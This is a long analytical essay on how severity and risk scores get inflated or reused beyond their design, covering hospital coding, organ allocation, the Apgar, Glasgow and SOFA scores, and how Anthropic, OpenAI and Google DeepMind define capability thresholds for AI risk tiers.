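Recording more risk factors lowers the adjusted death rate even if surgery doesn't improve, but surgery in New York probably did improve as well. Relias Media's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* reports that the state's risk-adjusted bypass mortality fell by more than 40% in five years. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarizes a study of patients aged 65 or older, which found that outcomes in New York improved significantly faster than the national average and that the state had the lowest risk-adjusted bypass mortality in the country in 1992. A comparison between states has to use records that every state keeps, so extra entries on New York's own forms are unlikely to explain that result.

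Paying more for higher risk scores also inflates them. Under a scheme called Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. The economist Michael Geruso argues in *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (UT News, 2015) that without this adjustment, insurers would design plans that appeal only to healthy people. Geruso and Layton estimate in *Upcoding* (2020) that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have under traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. If a plan receives $1,000 a month for a member of average risk, that is an extra $60 to $160 a month.

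Geruso and Layton studied whole local markets instead of directly comparing members of the two systems, because private plans may attract healthier people. The average score for everyone in an area should stay the same when people move between public and private cover. If the average rises as private plans grow, the likely reason is a difference in recording. Scores were highest in plans with the closest ties to doctors, such as doctor-owned plans, which makes sense because doctors record the diagnoses.

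### "Better recording"

English hospitals are measured by a mortality ratio much like the one for intensive care. In some versions, patients recorded as receiving palliative care (care for comfort rather than cure) have a high expected risk of death. Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths and 100 expected deaths. If staff add the palliative code to 20 patients' records and the model raises each patient's risk from 10% to 50%, expected deaths rise to 108 and the ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.93.

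NHFT Libraries Daily Health News' *A debate around how hospitals use data is needed* (2014) describes a report by the data company Dr Foster on the sharp rise in palliative care codes. Irwin Mitchell's *Hospitals covering up death stats*, a law firm's summary of press reports, gives figures for two hospital trusts. The share of deaths coded as palliative care rose from 9.9% in 2008 to 43.2% in 2012 at East and North Hertfordshire, and from 8.7% to 38.4% at King's College Hospital in London.

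Some newspapers called this fiddling. *It's Ok, Boss* (2014) includes the trusts' replies. East and North Hertfordshire pointed out that it was one of the few hospital groups to run an NHS hospice. Guy's and St Thomas' said it had improved its recording, and that a large cancer centre would naturally have more palliative patients than average.

These replies are plausible, and their general point is sound. Busy staff leave an item blank when nobody uses it and fill it in once it matters, so scores rise because the old ones were too low. The same may be true of some diagnoses in traditional Medicare and of lung disease in New York. But while a hospice or a cancer ward can explain a high share of palliative patients, it can explain a fourfold rise in four years only if the service was new or staff had previously failed to record most of its patients.

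The national trend also can't show whether patients became sicker or staff only recorded more illness. CHKS's *HSMRs and their use as a measure of quality* reports that the average predicted risk of death rose by about a third over five years. Published ratios fell, although the number of deaths did not. If deaths stayed constant, a rise of a third in expected deaths would cut the ratio by a quarter, whatever caused the rise.

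An independent doctor could tell honest recording from relabelling by rereading a sample of old and new patient files. If many dying patients in the old files have no palliative code, the hospital was under-recording. If patients in the new files have the code despite a good chance of recovery, the hospital is relabelling. Death rates among patients with the code are a weaker check, because they could also fall if staff who once used the code only for people in their last days may now be using it correctly for people with months to live.

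### Remedies

The evidence is strongest for replacing judgments with laboratory results. The share of liver patients in intensive care dropped as soon as being there stopped affecting a patient's place in the queue. Snyder describes a similar result for hearts. Before 1999, cities with more transplant centres had more heart patients in the most urgent category, but that pattern disappeared once the rules for the category became less subjective.

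In *Stealing Organs*, McMichael analysed every patient on the liver list between 2002 and 2017 and argues that transplant staff still routinely manipulated priority, even with laboratory inputs. Objective measurements can also be unfair. Women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine. According to Sandhu and Goldberg (2025), in *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation*, this could give them up to 2.4 fewer MELD points than men whose kidneys worked equally well.

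MELD 3.0, which the network adopted in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women, includes another blood protein and lowers the cap on creatinine from 4.0 to 3.0. An official analysis after three months found that women were receiving significantly more transplants. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92.9% of women and 93.9% of men survived 180 days on the list before the change, compared with 92.3% and 92.8% afterwards. The gap narrowed only because men's survival fell more, and Di Napoli and colleagues found no significant improvement. They note that women are also shorter, which makes it harder to find a liver that fits, and that they get fewer exception points because liver cancer is more common in men.

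In the United States, 11 regional review boards used to judge exceptions. *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, by Gish, Wong and colleagues, argued for a single national board because the regional boards were so inconsistent. The National Liver Review Board replaced them in May 2019. Ahn and colleagues found that the share of candidates with non-standard exceptions then fell from 21.5% to 12.8%.

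The official figures are consistent with stricter review, but other changes make them harder to interpret. In *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*, Foutz (2022) found fewer first-time requests and a lower approval rate for them. Her comparison covers 24 months after the change, 23 of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and new rules on how far livers could travel began at the same time. The share of first-time requests under "other" diagnoses fell from 40% to 21%, mostly because a better form let doctors enter liver cancer as liver cancer. Some relabelling therefore resulted from the old form, which required doctors to file liver cancer under "other" when a case did not meet the standard criteria or when they wanted to skip the six-month delay for administrative reasons.

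Caps limit the score a patient can receive through an exception. *Shrinking Giants* explains that since May 2019 liver cancer patients have received, after a six-month wait, the median score at transplant in their area minus 3. Where the median is 28, they get 25. Their scores no longer rise automatically as they wait, and they stay just behind the typical recipient even if scores rise across the area. The network has to keep the median current and updates it about every six months. Sandhu and Goldberg report that the changes to liver cancer exceptions reduced transplants for that disease without affecting deaths on the waiting list. A small Canadian study, *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, claims a benefit for other patients at one centre that had previously given liver cancer patients 22 points on listing.

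The evidence for auditing is much weaker. The fine in Illinois shows that an outrageous case can be punished, whereas Snyder's figures show a nationwide change within a year of the new rules. None of the liver, heart or English cases includes a comparison between hospitals that faced audits and similar hospitals that did not. Auditing is still the only one of these remedies that can show whether a particular entry is true, so it may be most useful for checking the others.

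Analysts can also correct for inflation statistically, but a uniform correction is unfair to honest participants. If Medicare cut every private plan's scores by 10%, a plan that had inflated its scores by 16% would still score about 4% too high, and one that had inflated them by 6% would score about 5% too low. A plan that hadn't inflated its scores would lose the full 10% and have a strong reason to start inflating them. Geruso instead recommends giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate.

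England's official mortality indicator makes no adjustment for palliative care because trusts record it in very different ways, according to NHS Digital's *Palliative care coding* (2023). Hospitals therefore can't improve their score by relabelling patients as palliative, but a hospital with many dying patients may look dangerous. To help readers take this into account, NHS Digital publishes each trust's palliative share beside its mortality figure.

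## Uses beyond the design purpose: accuracy studies and trials

A score can mislead even when nobody inflates it and all raters agree on it, because people use scores for purposes they weren't designed for. Some people have treated a low Apgar score as proof that a baby lacked oxygen, or as a prediction of disability. Emergency doctors use the Glasgow Coma Scale to decide who needs a breathing tube. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals planned to use SOFA to decide who would get a ventilator if they ran short.

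### Apgar scores and disability

Apgar wanted to compare obstetric practices, and her five signs describe a baby at a single moment. Doctors later used the score to judge whether a baby had suffered asphyxia, a harmful lack of oxygen around birth, and to predict whether the child would be disabled.

The American pediatric and obstetric bodies reject both uses in their 2015 statement, *The Apgar Score*. It rules out using the score to make predictions for individual babies, and it says that a low score alone cannot be treated as evidence or a consequence of asphyxia. An earlier version had already called it inappropriate to use the score to predict specific neurologic outcomes in term babies, and had found no consistent data on what the score means in premature babies. DONA International's *A New Policy Statement on the Apgar Score from ACOG and AAP* dates that version to 2006. The two bodies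 probably repeated the warning about prediction in 2015 because not everyone had followed it.

A low Apgar score doesn't establish that a newborn lacked oxygen, because several other things can also make a baby limp and slow to breathe. The mother's anaesthetic can do so, as Apgar's series suggested, and a very premature baby may score low because of immaturity. A score that staff give during resuscitation also isn't equivalent to one for a baby who is breathing unaided.

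Using Apgar scores to predict later outcomes is more tempting, because low scores are associated with worse outcomes in large groups. Besides the newborn deaths that Casey and colleagues counted, researchers have linked low scores to cerebral palsy, seizures and even food allergy.

A high relative risk can still make a poor forecast when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 newborns have a low score and that 200 of the 100,000 later develop a certain disability (these figures are invented):

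| Five-minute score | Later disabled | Not disabled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Normal | 150 | 98,850 | 99,000 |

The risk of this disability is 5% after a low score, 33 times the 0.15% risk after a normal one. But a doctor who predicted the disability for every low-scoring baby would be wrong 95% of the time. Three-quarters of the disabled children had normal scores, and the c-statistic for this single cut-off is only 0.62.

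The same table can mislead a reader who uses it to infer what caused the disabilities. At the ordinary risk, only one or two of the 1,000 low-scoring babies would have become disabled, but this doesn't show that a problem during labour disabled the other 48. An infection or a brain malformation that began long before labour could cause both the low score and the disability. Studies of brain injury from lack of oxygen have a further problem. Doctors often use a low Apgar score to diagnose that injury, so part of any link between the two comes from the diagnosis itself.

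### "Less than 8, intubate"

Teasdale and Jennett devised the Glasgow scale so that doctors and nurses could assess impaired consciousness at the bedside. Emergency doctors also use it to decide when to intubate, which means putting a tube into the windpipe, partly to keep vomit out of the lungs. Their rhyme is "less than 8, intubate", though in practice the cut-off is usually 8 or less. Sanders, McKee and Jackson (2024), in *Articles You Might Have Missed*, explain that when an injured patient scores that low, doctors fear the airway won't stay open.

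A drunk or drugged patient can have the same score for a different reason and wake up a few hours later. Doctors have disagreed about whether the rule makes sense for these patients, but they intubate more than 20,000 people with poisoning each year in the United States. Intubation can itself cause harm, including low oxygen, broken teeth and the pneumonia it is meant to prevent.

In *Effect of Noninvasive Airway Management of Comatose Patients With Acute Poisoning*, Freund, Viglino and colleagues (2023) report NICO, which they believe is the only randomized trial on the question. Between May 2021 and April 2023, doctors at 20 French emergency departments and one intensive care unit enrolled adults with suspected poisoning and a Glasgow score below 9. They excluded patients who needed a tube immediately, might have a brain injury, or had taken certain heart drugs or a single poison with an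 antidote.

The doctors opened a sealed envelope to learn each patient's group. In one group, they withheld the tube for four hours, or until the patient's score rose above 8, unless the patient vomited, had a seizure, went into shock or stayed short of oxygen despite being given more through the nose. In the other group, they decided whether to use it as they normally would. The analysis covered 225 patients with a median score of 6. Half were 33 or younger, and alcohol was involved in two-thirds of cases.

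| | Tube withheld (116 patients) | Usual practice (109 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Intubated | 16% | 58% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 40% | 66% |
| Median time in intensive care | 0 hours | 24 hours |
| Median time in hospital | 21.5 hours | 37 hours |
| Complication of intubation | 6.0% | 14.7% |
| Pneumonia | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| Died in hospital | 0 | 0 |

For the main result, Freund and colleagues compared every patient in one group with every patient in the other, giving 12,644 pairs (116 × 109). If only one patient in a pair survived, that patient won. If both survived, the one with the shorter stay in intensive care won, and total time in hospital settled any ties. Patients in the group without routine tubes won 8,166 pairs and lost 4,404, a win ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.58).

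Since nobody died, time in intensive care decided about four-fifths of the pairs. In France, patients whom an ambulance doctor intubates go directly to intensive care, so intubating fewer patients shortens these stays almost automatically. Doing so still spares patients an unpleasant procedure and frees beds, but the shorter stays are weaker evidence that the tube itself does harm. The difference in pneumonia could be chance (the confidence interval runs from 15.9 percentage points lower to 0.3 higher). Complications were rarer mainly because doctors did fewer intubations. With no deaths among 116 patients, the true death rate under the restrictive approach could be as high as about 2.5%.

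The trial also did not test the rhyme directly. Every patient in the comparison group had a score of 8 or less, but doctors used their own judgment and left 42% of them without a tube. Following the rule strictly would presumably have led to even more time in intensive care, but no one in the trial did so. The results also do not apply to people with head injuries, for whom the cut-off was meant, because the trial excluded them. Freund and colleagues list as a limitation that the Glasgow scale was not explicitly designed to predict who will inhale vomit or need a tube.

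A small later study, *Airway management in acutely poisoned patients*, looked back at patients with scores of 8 or less who had reached hospital without a breathing tube. None died, two later needed a ventilator, and 6.8% developed lung inflammation from inhaled stomach contents. These results agree with NICO but add little evidence, because doctors chose which patients to leave without a tube and may have picked the safest ones.

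### Mild, moderate and severe

Even for head injuries, doctors use the Glasgow total for more than it can support. They call an injury mild at 13 to 15, moderate at 9 to 12 and severe at 3 to 8. In *Beyond mild, moderate, and severe traumatic brain injury*, Nelson, Magnus and colleagues trace these labels to the early 1980s, when researchers wanted names for groups of patients. The labels soon became routine in clinics, where a patient may take "mild" to mean that they will recover.

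Over 90% of traumatic brain injuries count as mild, including some with poor outcomes. In the American study that Nelson and colleagues used, 1,162 of 2,545 patients had visible injury on a brain scan, but only 483 had a moderate or severe score. So at least 600 patients with visible injury had a mild score or no recorded score. Even if all the missing scores were moderate or severe, about three in ten "mild" patients had visible injury. All the patients were at major trauma centres and had doctors who ordered a scan, so the share among all mild injuries is surely lower.

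*A new characterisation of acute traumatic brain injury* (Manley, Dams-O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the three labels with a framework called CBI-M, which an initiative of the US National Institutes of Health developed with 94 participants from 14 countries. It has four parts: clinical signs, blood markers of brain damage, imaging, and "modifiers" such as age, medical history and the cause of the injury. The clinical part keeps the full Glasgow scale and adds the pupils' reaction to light.

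In *The CBI-M framework for characterization of traumatic brain injury* (2026), Pisică, Mikolić and colleagues tested the framework on 4,509 patients from Europe and Israel and 2,552 from the United States. The c-statistics below compare the clinical part alone with the full framework.

| Outcome | Europe and Israel, clinical part only | Europe and Israel, full | US, clinical part only | US, full |
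|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within six months | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Death or severe disability at six months | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Poor quality of life at six months | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The Glasgow total and the pupils already predicted well which patients would die. They predicted survivors' later quality of life little or no better than guessing. Adding the modifiers improved this second prediction most, which makes sense because a patient's earlier health also affects life after an injury.

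Pisică and colleagues did not check calibration, so their results give no reason to trust a percentage that a doctor might quote to a family. The blood samples were also taken late, typically 13 to 16 hours after the injury, when many early decisions had already been made. Brennan and Teasdale (a co-creator of the Glasgow scale) object that CBI-M is much more complex than the scale and say its supporters should also consider ease of use and reproducibility. The new study provides the accuracy data they demanded but does not address this practical objection. A nurse can repeat the Glasgow assessment every hour without equipment, and many hospitals don't yet have the blood tests.

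### SOFA and the ventilator plans

The original SOFA paper describes the score as "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications", as quoted in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024). Yet *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, which presents a rival score, states that SOFA was originally designed to predict deaths from sepsis.

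When hospitals feared running out of ventilators in 2020, they wanted to give them to the patients most likely to survive. Healio's *SOFA score inadequate for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports that a survey found 26 different rationing policies in American hospitals, 20 of which used SOFA. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, describe three influential systems with different cut-offs:

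| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0 to 5 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 8 |
| Second | 6 to 8 | 8 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| Third | 9 to 11 | 12 or more | 12 to 14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | none | 15 or more |

A patient with a score of 7 would be in the top group in New York and Maryland but not in Pennsylvania. In a severe shortage, when only the top group gets a ventilator, that could decide whether the patient lives.

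Robert Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA at the point when a hospital would have to make this choice. According to ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*, they used records from 18 intensive care units in the southwestern United States and calculated each patient's score from the worst values in the 48 hours before intubation. Of 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia and enough data, 400 died or went to a hospice. Healio reports a c-statistic of 0.59 for SOFA and 0.66 for age alone. Neither is good, and SOFA's is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

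One explanation is that these patients' scores were too alike. All of them had failing lungs, and most had 3 or 4 points for breathing. For circulation, 95% had 0 or 1 point, as did 96% for the liver, so those two items did little to distinguish patients. The study also left out 297 patients with incomplete records, which may have affected the result.

Sherak and colleagues repeated the comparison in 75,601 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic and in 2,648 people with COVID-19 at five Yale health system hospitals. Most of the people with COVID-19 never needed intensive care.

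| Patients | SOFA | Age |
|---|---|---|
| All COVID-19 admissions | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| COVID-19, intensive care only | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Intensive care, 2014 to 2015 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

SOFA predicted death tolerably well in ordinary intensive care but poorly in COVID-19, a new disease that was especially dangerous to older people. Sherak and colleagues doubt that this was because the COVID-19 patients' scores were too similar, since they varied as much as the earlier patients' scores. That argument is weaker for patients about to be intubated, whose organ failure varied less.

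The cut-offs were also a problem. Many plans treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. In the Yale group, only 33% of patients with such scores died, and survival fell below half only at scores of 12 or more. *Modeling Outcomes Using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)* applied rationing rules to past patients and found that the rules would have marked over half of the sample as candidates for losing a ventilator. Of 117 such patients, 28 (24%) had survived, compared with 32% of the whole sample. Taking ventilators from people with a 24% chance of survival to help people whose chances are not much better would save few lives for each one lost.

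These harms are hypothetical. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in spring 2021 that no hospital had yet needed to use its rationing plan. The studies use patients who did get treatment to show whom the plans would have turned away.

### Equal scores, different risks

In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) checked SOFA's calibration separately for Black and white patients. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of a rationing plan, 9.4% of all Black patients would wrongly have missed the highest priority. The gap narrowed when they removed creatinine, the blood test SOFA uses to score the kidneys. Black patients have higher creatinine levels on average than white patients with the same kidney function, so they can get points for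 kidney failure they don't have.

Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and white patients had almost identical distributions of total scores, with a median of 4 in both groups. But in Pennsylvania's top priority group, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died. The Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average, which explains part of the difference, but some remained after adjusting for age, diagnosis and chronic illness.

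To estimate how many people this would affect, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients until the death rates of Black and white patients who qualified were equal, which took 2 points. By this measure, Pennsylvania's system would wrongly deny top priority in 2,601 of 16,688 stays by Black patients (15.6%) during a severe shortage.

This figure probably overstates the problem. It equalizes the average risk of everyone who meets the cut-off, and that average depends heavily on patients with very low scores, who would get a ventilator under any plan. A new cut-off would affect only the patients near it. Among patients who scored 6 to 8, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of white patients died. Judging by how steeply deaths rise from one score group to the next, that difference corresponds to less than one SOFA point. The bias is real, but a 2-point correction would move some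 Black patients ahead of white patients with a lower risk of death.

Results differed in COVID-19 patients. At Yale, Black and white patients with similar scores of 3 or more died at similar rates. But *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, which used patients from the same hospitals, found that Black patients were more likely to have a score of 6 or more. If equal scores mean equal risk, the score is calibrated across race, but a plan based on it would still turn away a larger share of Black patients because they are more likely to arrive very ill. Removing creatinine from the score would not solve that. Someone would have to decide whether the plan's only aim is to save the most lives. Miller and colleagues mention proposals to reserve some resources for people from disadvantaged areas.

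Other severity scores share this problem with SOFA. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA, a version of APACHE and a third score all predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, especially among Black and Hispanic patients. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, an early check of the revised SOFA, found that SOFA-2 was similarly calibrated across recorded racial groups but predicted too few deaths among patients whose race was unknown.

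### Why people reuse scores

None of these studies asked people why they had borrowed a score, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The most obvious is convenience. Staff record an Apgar score for almost every hospital birth, so researchers already have a variable for studying nearly any childhood condition. Yale's computers calculated SOFA for every admitted patient every four hours. A hospital that needed a rationing plan within weeks could use that number immediately, whereas building and testing a new score would have taken months.

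A number can also seem more objective than it is. A SOFA total seems free of favouritism because it comes mostly from blood tests and monitors, but somebody chose the cut-offs, and the kidney item treats patients unequally. People may forget a score's limits more easily than its value, because only the value is copied from the scoring process into the record, and the limits are described in the original paper. An AI risk tier could be misread in the same way if an insurer or a government buyer took a tier meant for choosing safeguards as a forecast of harm.

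Scores also spare people painful decisions, and a doctor who has to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another may be relieved to follow a rule. *Modeling Outcomes Using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)* argues that the rules would only partly have provided this relief, because they marked so many patients for exclusion that doctors would still have had to choose among them. That would have brought back the bias and distress that the score was supposed to remove.

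### Judgment as the alternative

Defenders of a borrowed score can reply that doctors would otherwise have to rely on their own judgment, which may be worse. Exhausted doctors at different hospitals would probably disagree about who should get the last ventilator, as anaesthetists disagree about the ASA classes, and they might favour patients who resemble them. A flawed score at least leaves a record that researchers can check. Ashana, Miller and their colleagues could measure SOFA's racial bias only because SOFA is a fixed rule that they could apply to old records.

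The NICO trial gives this reply some support. Its comparison group relied on doctors' discretion, and patients did better when doctors followed a short list of reasons to intubate. The trial is therefore evidence against a borrowed cut-off, but it also supports using a written rule that fits the decision. The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool predicted deaths slightly better when analysts combined it with the clinician's own estimate, which suggests a compromise that uses both scores and judgment.

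The reply is weaker for ventilators. The Raschke and Yale studies compared SOFA with age but not with the predictions of doctors at the bedside, so they don't show whether SOFA or the doctors would have chosen better. A score that barely beats chance can also do little to improve doctors' judgment, and because it looks precise, it may discourage them from using that judgment.

### What a new use has to pass

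Even if a severity score works well for its original purpose, researchers need to test it before using it for a new one. They need to test it on the patients it will now affect, at the time of the new decision, and against the outcome that matters for that decision. They should check calibration near the cut-off and in each large group of patients, because a score with a decent c-statistic can still be poorly calibrated in both. They should also compare the score with the simplest alternative, which in COVID-19 was the patient's age.

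*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* comes close to this for predicting survival. It studied 7,660 severely ill patients at 22 hospitals during the pandemic and found that ten more years of age raised the risk of death as much as 2.6 more SOFA points. It then added age to SOFA and tested the combined score on a separate set of patients. The combined score predicted survival better than SOFA alone and was better calibrated for white, Black and Hispanic patients, although some disparities remained. C-TIME was instead built from scratch on patients about to go on a ventilator, and reached a c-statistic of 0.75.

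Using either score to ration care would also count age against patients, which many people consider unfair whether or not it is accurate. Accuracy studies also can't show whether acting on a score helps patients. To test that, researchers need to compare patients whose doctors act on the score with patients whose doctors don't, ideally assigning patients at random, as NICO did for its list of reasons to intubate. A randomized trial of ventilator rationing would be much harder to justify, so plans for the next shortage will probably have to rely on accuracy studies and simulations. Sherak and colleagues warn that if the next pandemic is also a new disease, a score that worked in earlier patients may fail again.

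## How developers and governments define AI risk tiers

Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland set different cutoffs, but all three used the SOFA score. AI developers have no shared score. Each company writes its own description of the abilities it considers dangerous, and its own staff decide whether a model has them.

### The documents in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. For each capability threshold, it lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply and those it thinks the whole industry should apply. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because it fears that if one developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. The thresholds therefore only partly determine its safeguards in advance. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic still plans to keep protections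 at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters on dangerous requests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the Critical level in its *Path to Astra*.

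Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Its Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that, without safeguards, could lead to severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels below some of them for significant but less than severe risks. The tracked levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), but not cyberattacks.

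OpenAI and Anthropic each also publish a second document for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three numbered tiers for most risks, with written examples. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also has tiers, and the company keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go beyond the law or differ from it. A company can therefore rate the same model twice under two sets of definitions.

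The table shortens the thresholds in the three main frameworks. Google's cyber wording is from version 3.0 (September 2025), which Anterola and colleagues quote.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Critical: without human help, exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
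| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them. New weapons: replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | A tracked level for significant risk and at least one critical level for severe risk |
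| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical levels for research abilities that could weaken society's control of AI risks |

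### One model under three cyber definitions

A hypothetical model can break into the network of an ordinary mid-sized company from start to finish without help, but it rarely finds new flaws in the systems that run banks or power stations.

OpenAI would probably put this model at High, because it automates whole attacks on targets with reasonable defences. It does not reach Critical, because it fails against most hardened systems.

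Whether a model reaches Google's cyber threshold depends on what criminals would do with it. The threshold concerns expected harm (the harm of each possible outcome, weighted by its likelihood) beyond what would occur without generative AI. Suppose criminals already break into more company networks than they can extort money from. A model that made break-ins easier would then add little harm and stay below the threshold. If a model with the same abilities instead enabled thousands of new criminals to extort companies, it could be above the threshold.

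Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber tier. In an earlier version, Anthropic mentioned cyberattacks but described the exact threshold as unclear, and it dropped the category in February 2026. The company still tests for cyber abilities, and its compliance framework has tiers for them. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and evaluating the thresholds can be challenging.

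So the same model is rated High, possibly below the threshold, or unrated, depending on the framework. If its successor could also break into many hardened critical systems by itself, OpenAI would rate the successor Critical. Google has only one cyber level in the wording above, so a model that had already reached it would stay there.

The mismatch can also go the other way. A model that gives a government's hackers excellent advice on how to shut down a power grid, but automates nothing, could add a great deal of expected harm and so cross Google's threshold. Whether it reaches OpenAI's High level depends on whether a shortage of expert advice counts as a "bottleneck" to scaling attacks. Because neither definition is simply stricter than the other, no table could convert one company's tiers into the other's. Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High level and Google's threshold close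 enough to harmonize, since both concern large attacks on defended targets, but they find no equivalent of Critical at the other two companies.

Even OpenAI's own descriptions of its Critical level differ. The Preparedness Framework's definition requires working exploits "of all severity levels" in "critical systems". In OpenAI's plain-language explanation of September 2026, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model that could exploit only minor flaws in well-protected office software would fit the explanation but not the definition. OpenAI may just have simplified the explanation for a general audience, but an outsider applying the threshold would need to know which wording counts.

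### Biological weapons and the choice of baseline

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons describe nearly the same ability, which is helping someone with basic training. OpenAI requires the help to be meaningful compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a team with access to nothing better than the best AI models of 2023, whereas OpenAI's Critical level gives no date.

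Whether a model exceeds a risk threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory plan using 2021 tools, that three successive models raise this to 11%, 17% and 23%, and that a company considers an increase of 10 percentage points too much. The second and third models exceed that threshold if the baseline is 2021 tools, but none of the three does if each is compared with the model or tools that came just before it.

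| Model | Novices who succeed | Increase over 2021 tools | Increase over the previous best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Second | 17% | 12 points | 6 points |
| Third | 23% | 18 points | 6 points |

The second model crosses the threshold when compared with the tools of 2021, but no model crosses it when compared with the best tool already available, even though novices have become more than four times as likely to succeed. A fixed baseline works like an old APACHE equation, which shows how much hospitals overall have changed since it was fitted. However, testers have to limit the comparison group to 2021 tools, which gets harder every year as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and software.

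Tools that are already available can still affect a developer's decision to release a model that has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release adds little risk. Anthropic allows this kind of argument too, but if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The argument is reasonable for one release, but if every company justifies its releases by pointing to the others, the total risk can rise a long way without any of them having to stop.

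Outsiders could check the thresholds for novices with an uplift study if the developer gave them the model without its safeguards. They would still have to decide how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". The thresholds for new weapons are much harder to check. Anthropic's threshold concerns the work of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and a realistic test of whether a model can replace them would come close to developing a weapon.

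### AI research and the speed of progress

The thresholds for AI research contain the most numbers. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The new speed must be twice both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

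"Double" here means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, larger computers and better methods together make training 9 times as effective in a normal year. Two such years would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), so reaching the threshold would take an 81-fold gain within one year, not 18-fold.

OpenAI's Critical level requires a bigger acceleration than the doubling of pace in Anthropic's definition. Its example is a leap like the one from o1 to o3 taking four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. That implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace, or 10 weeks at double that pace. A company that kept making such leaps every 7 weeks because of automation could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not this part of OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the companies start from different baselines and may measure progress differently.

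Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", even though its definition includes numbers. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it added that a steady pace of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

An outsider can estimate the speed of progress from public models but can't see unreleased ones, and would struggle to tell how much of the acceleration came from automation. The other measures depend even more on inside knowledge. Only OpenAI knows how productive its researchers were in 2024, and only Anthropic can say what replacing its staff would involve. Google DeepMind may also use evidence about how much AI has sped up its own research. It reasons that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, whereas attackers might work harder than its testers to get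 dangerous help from a model.

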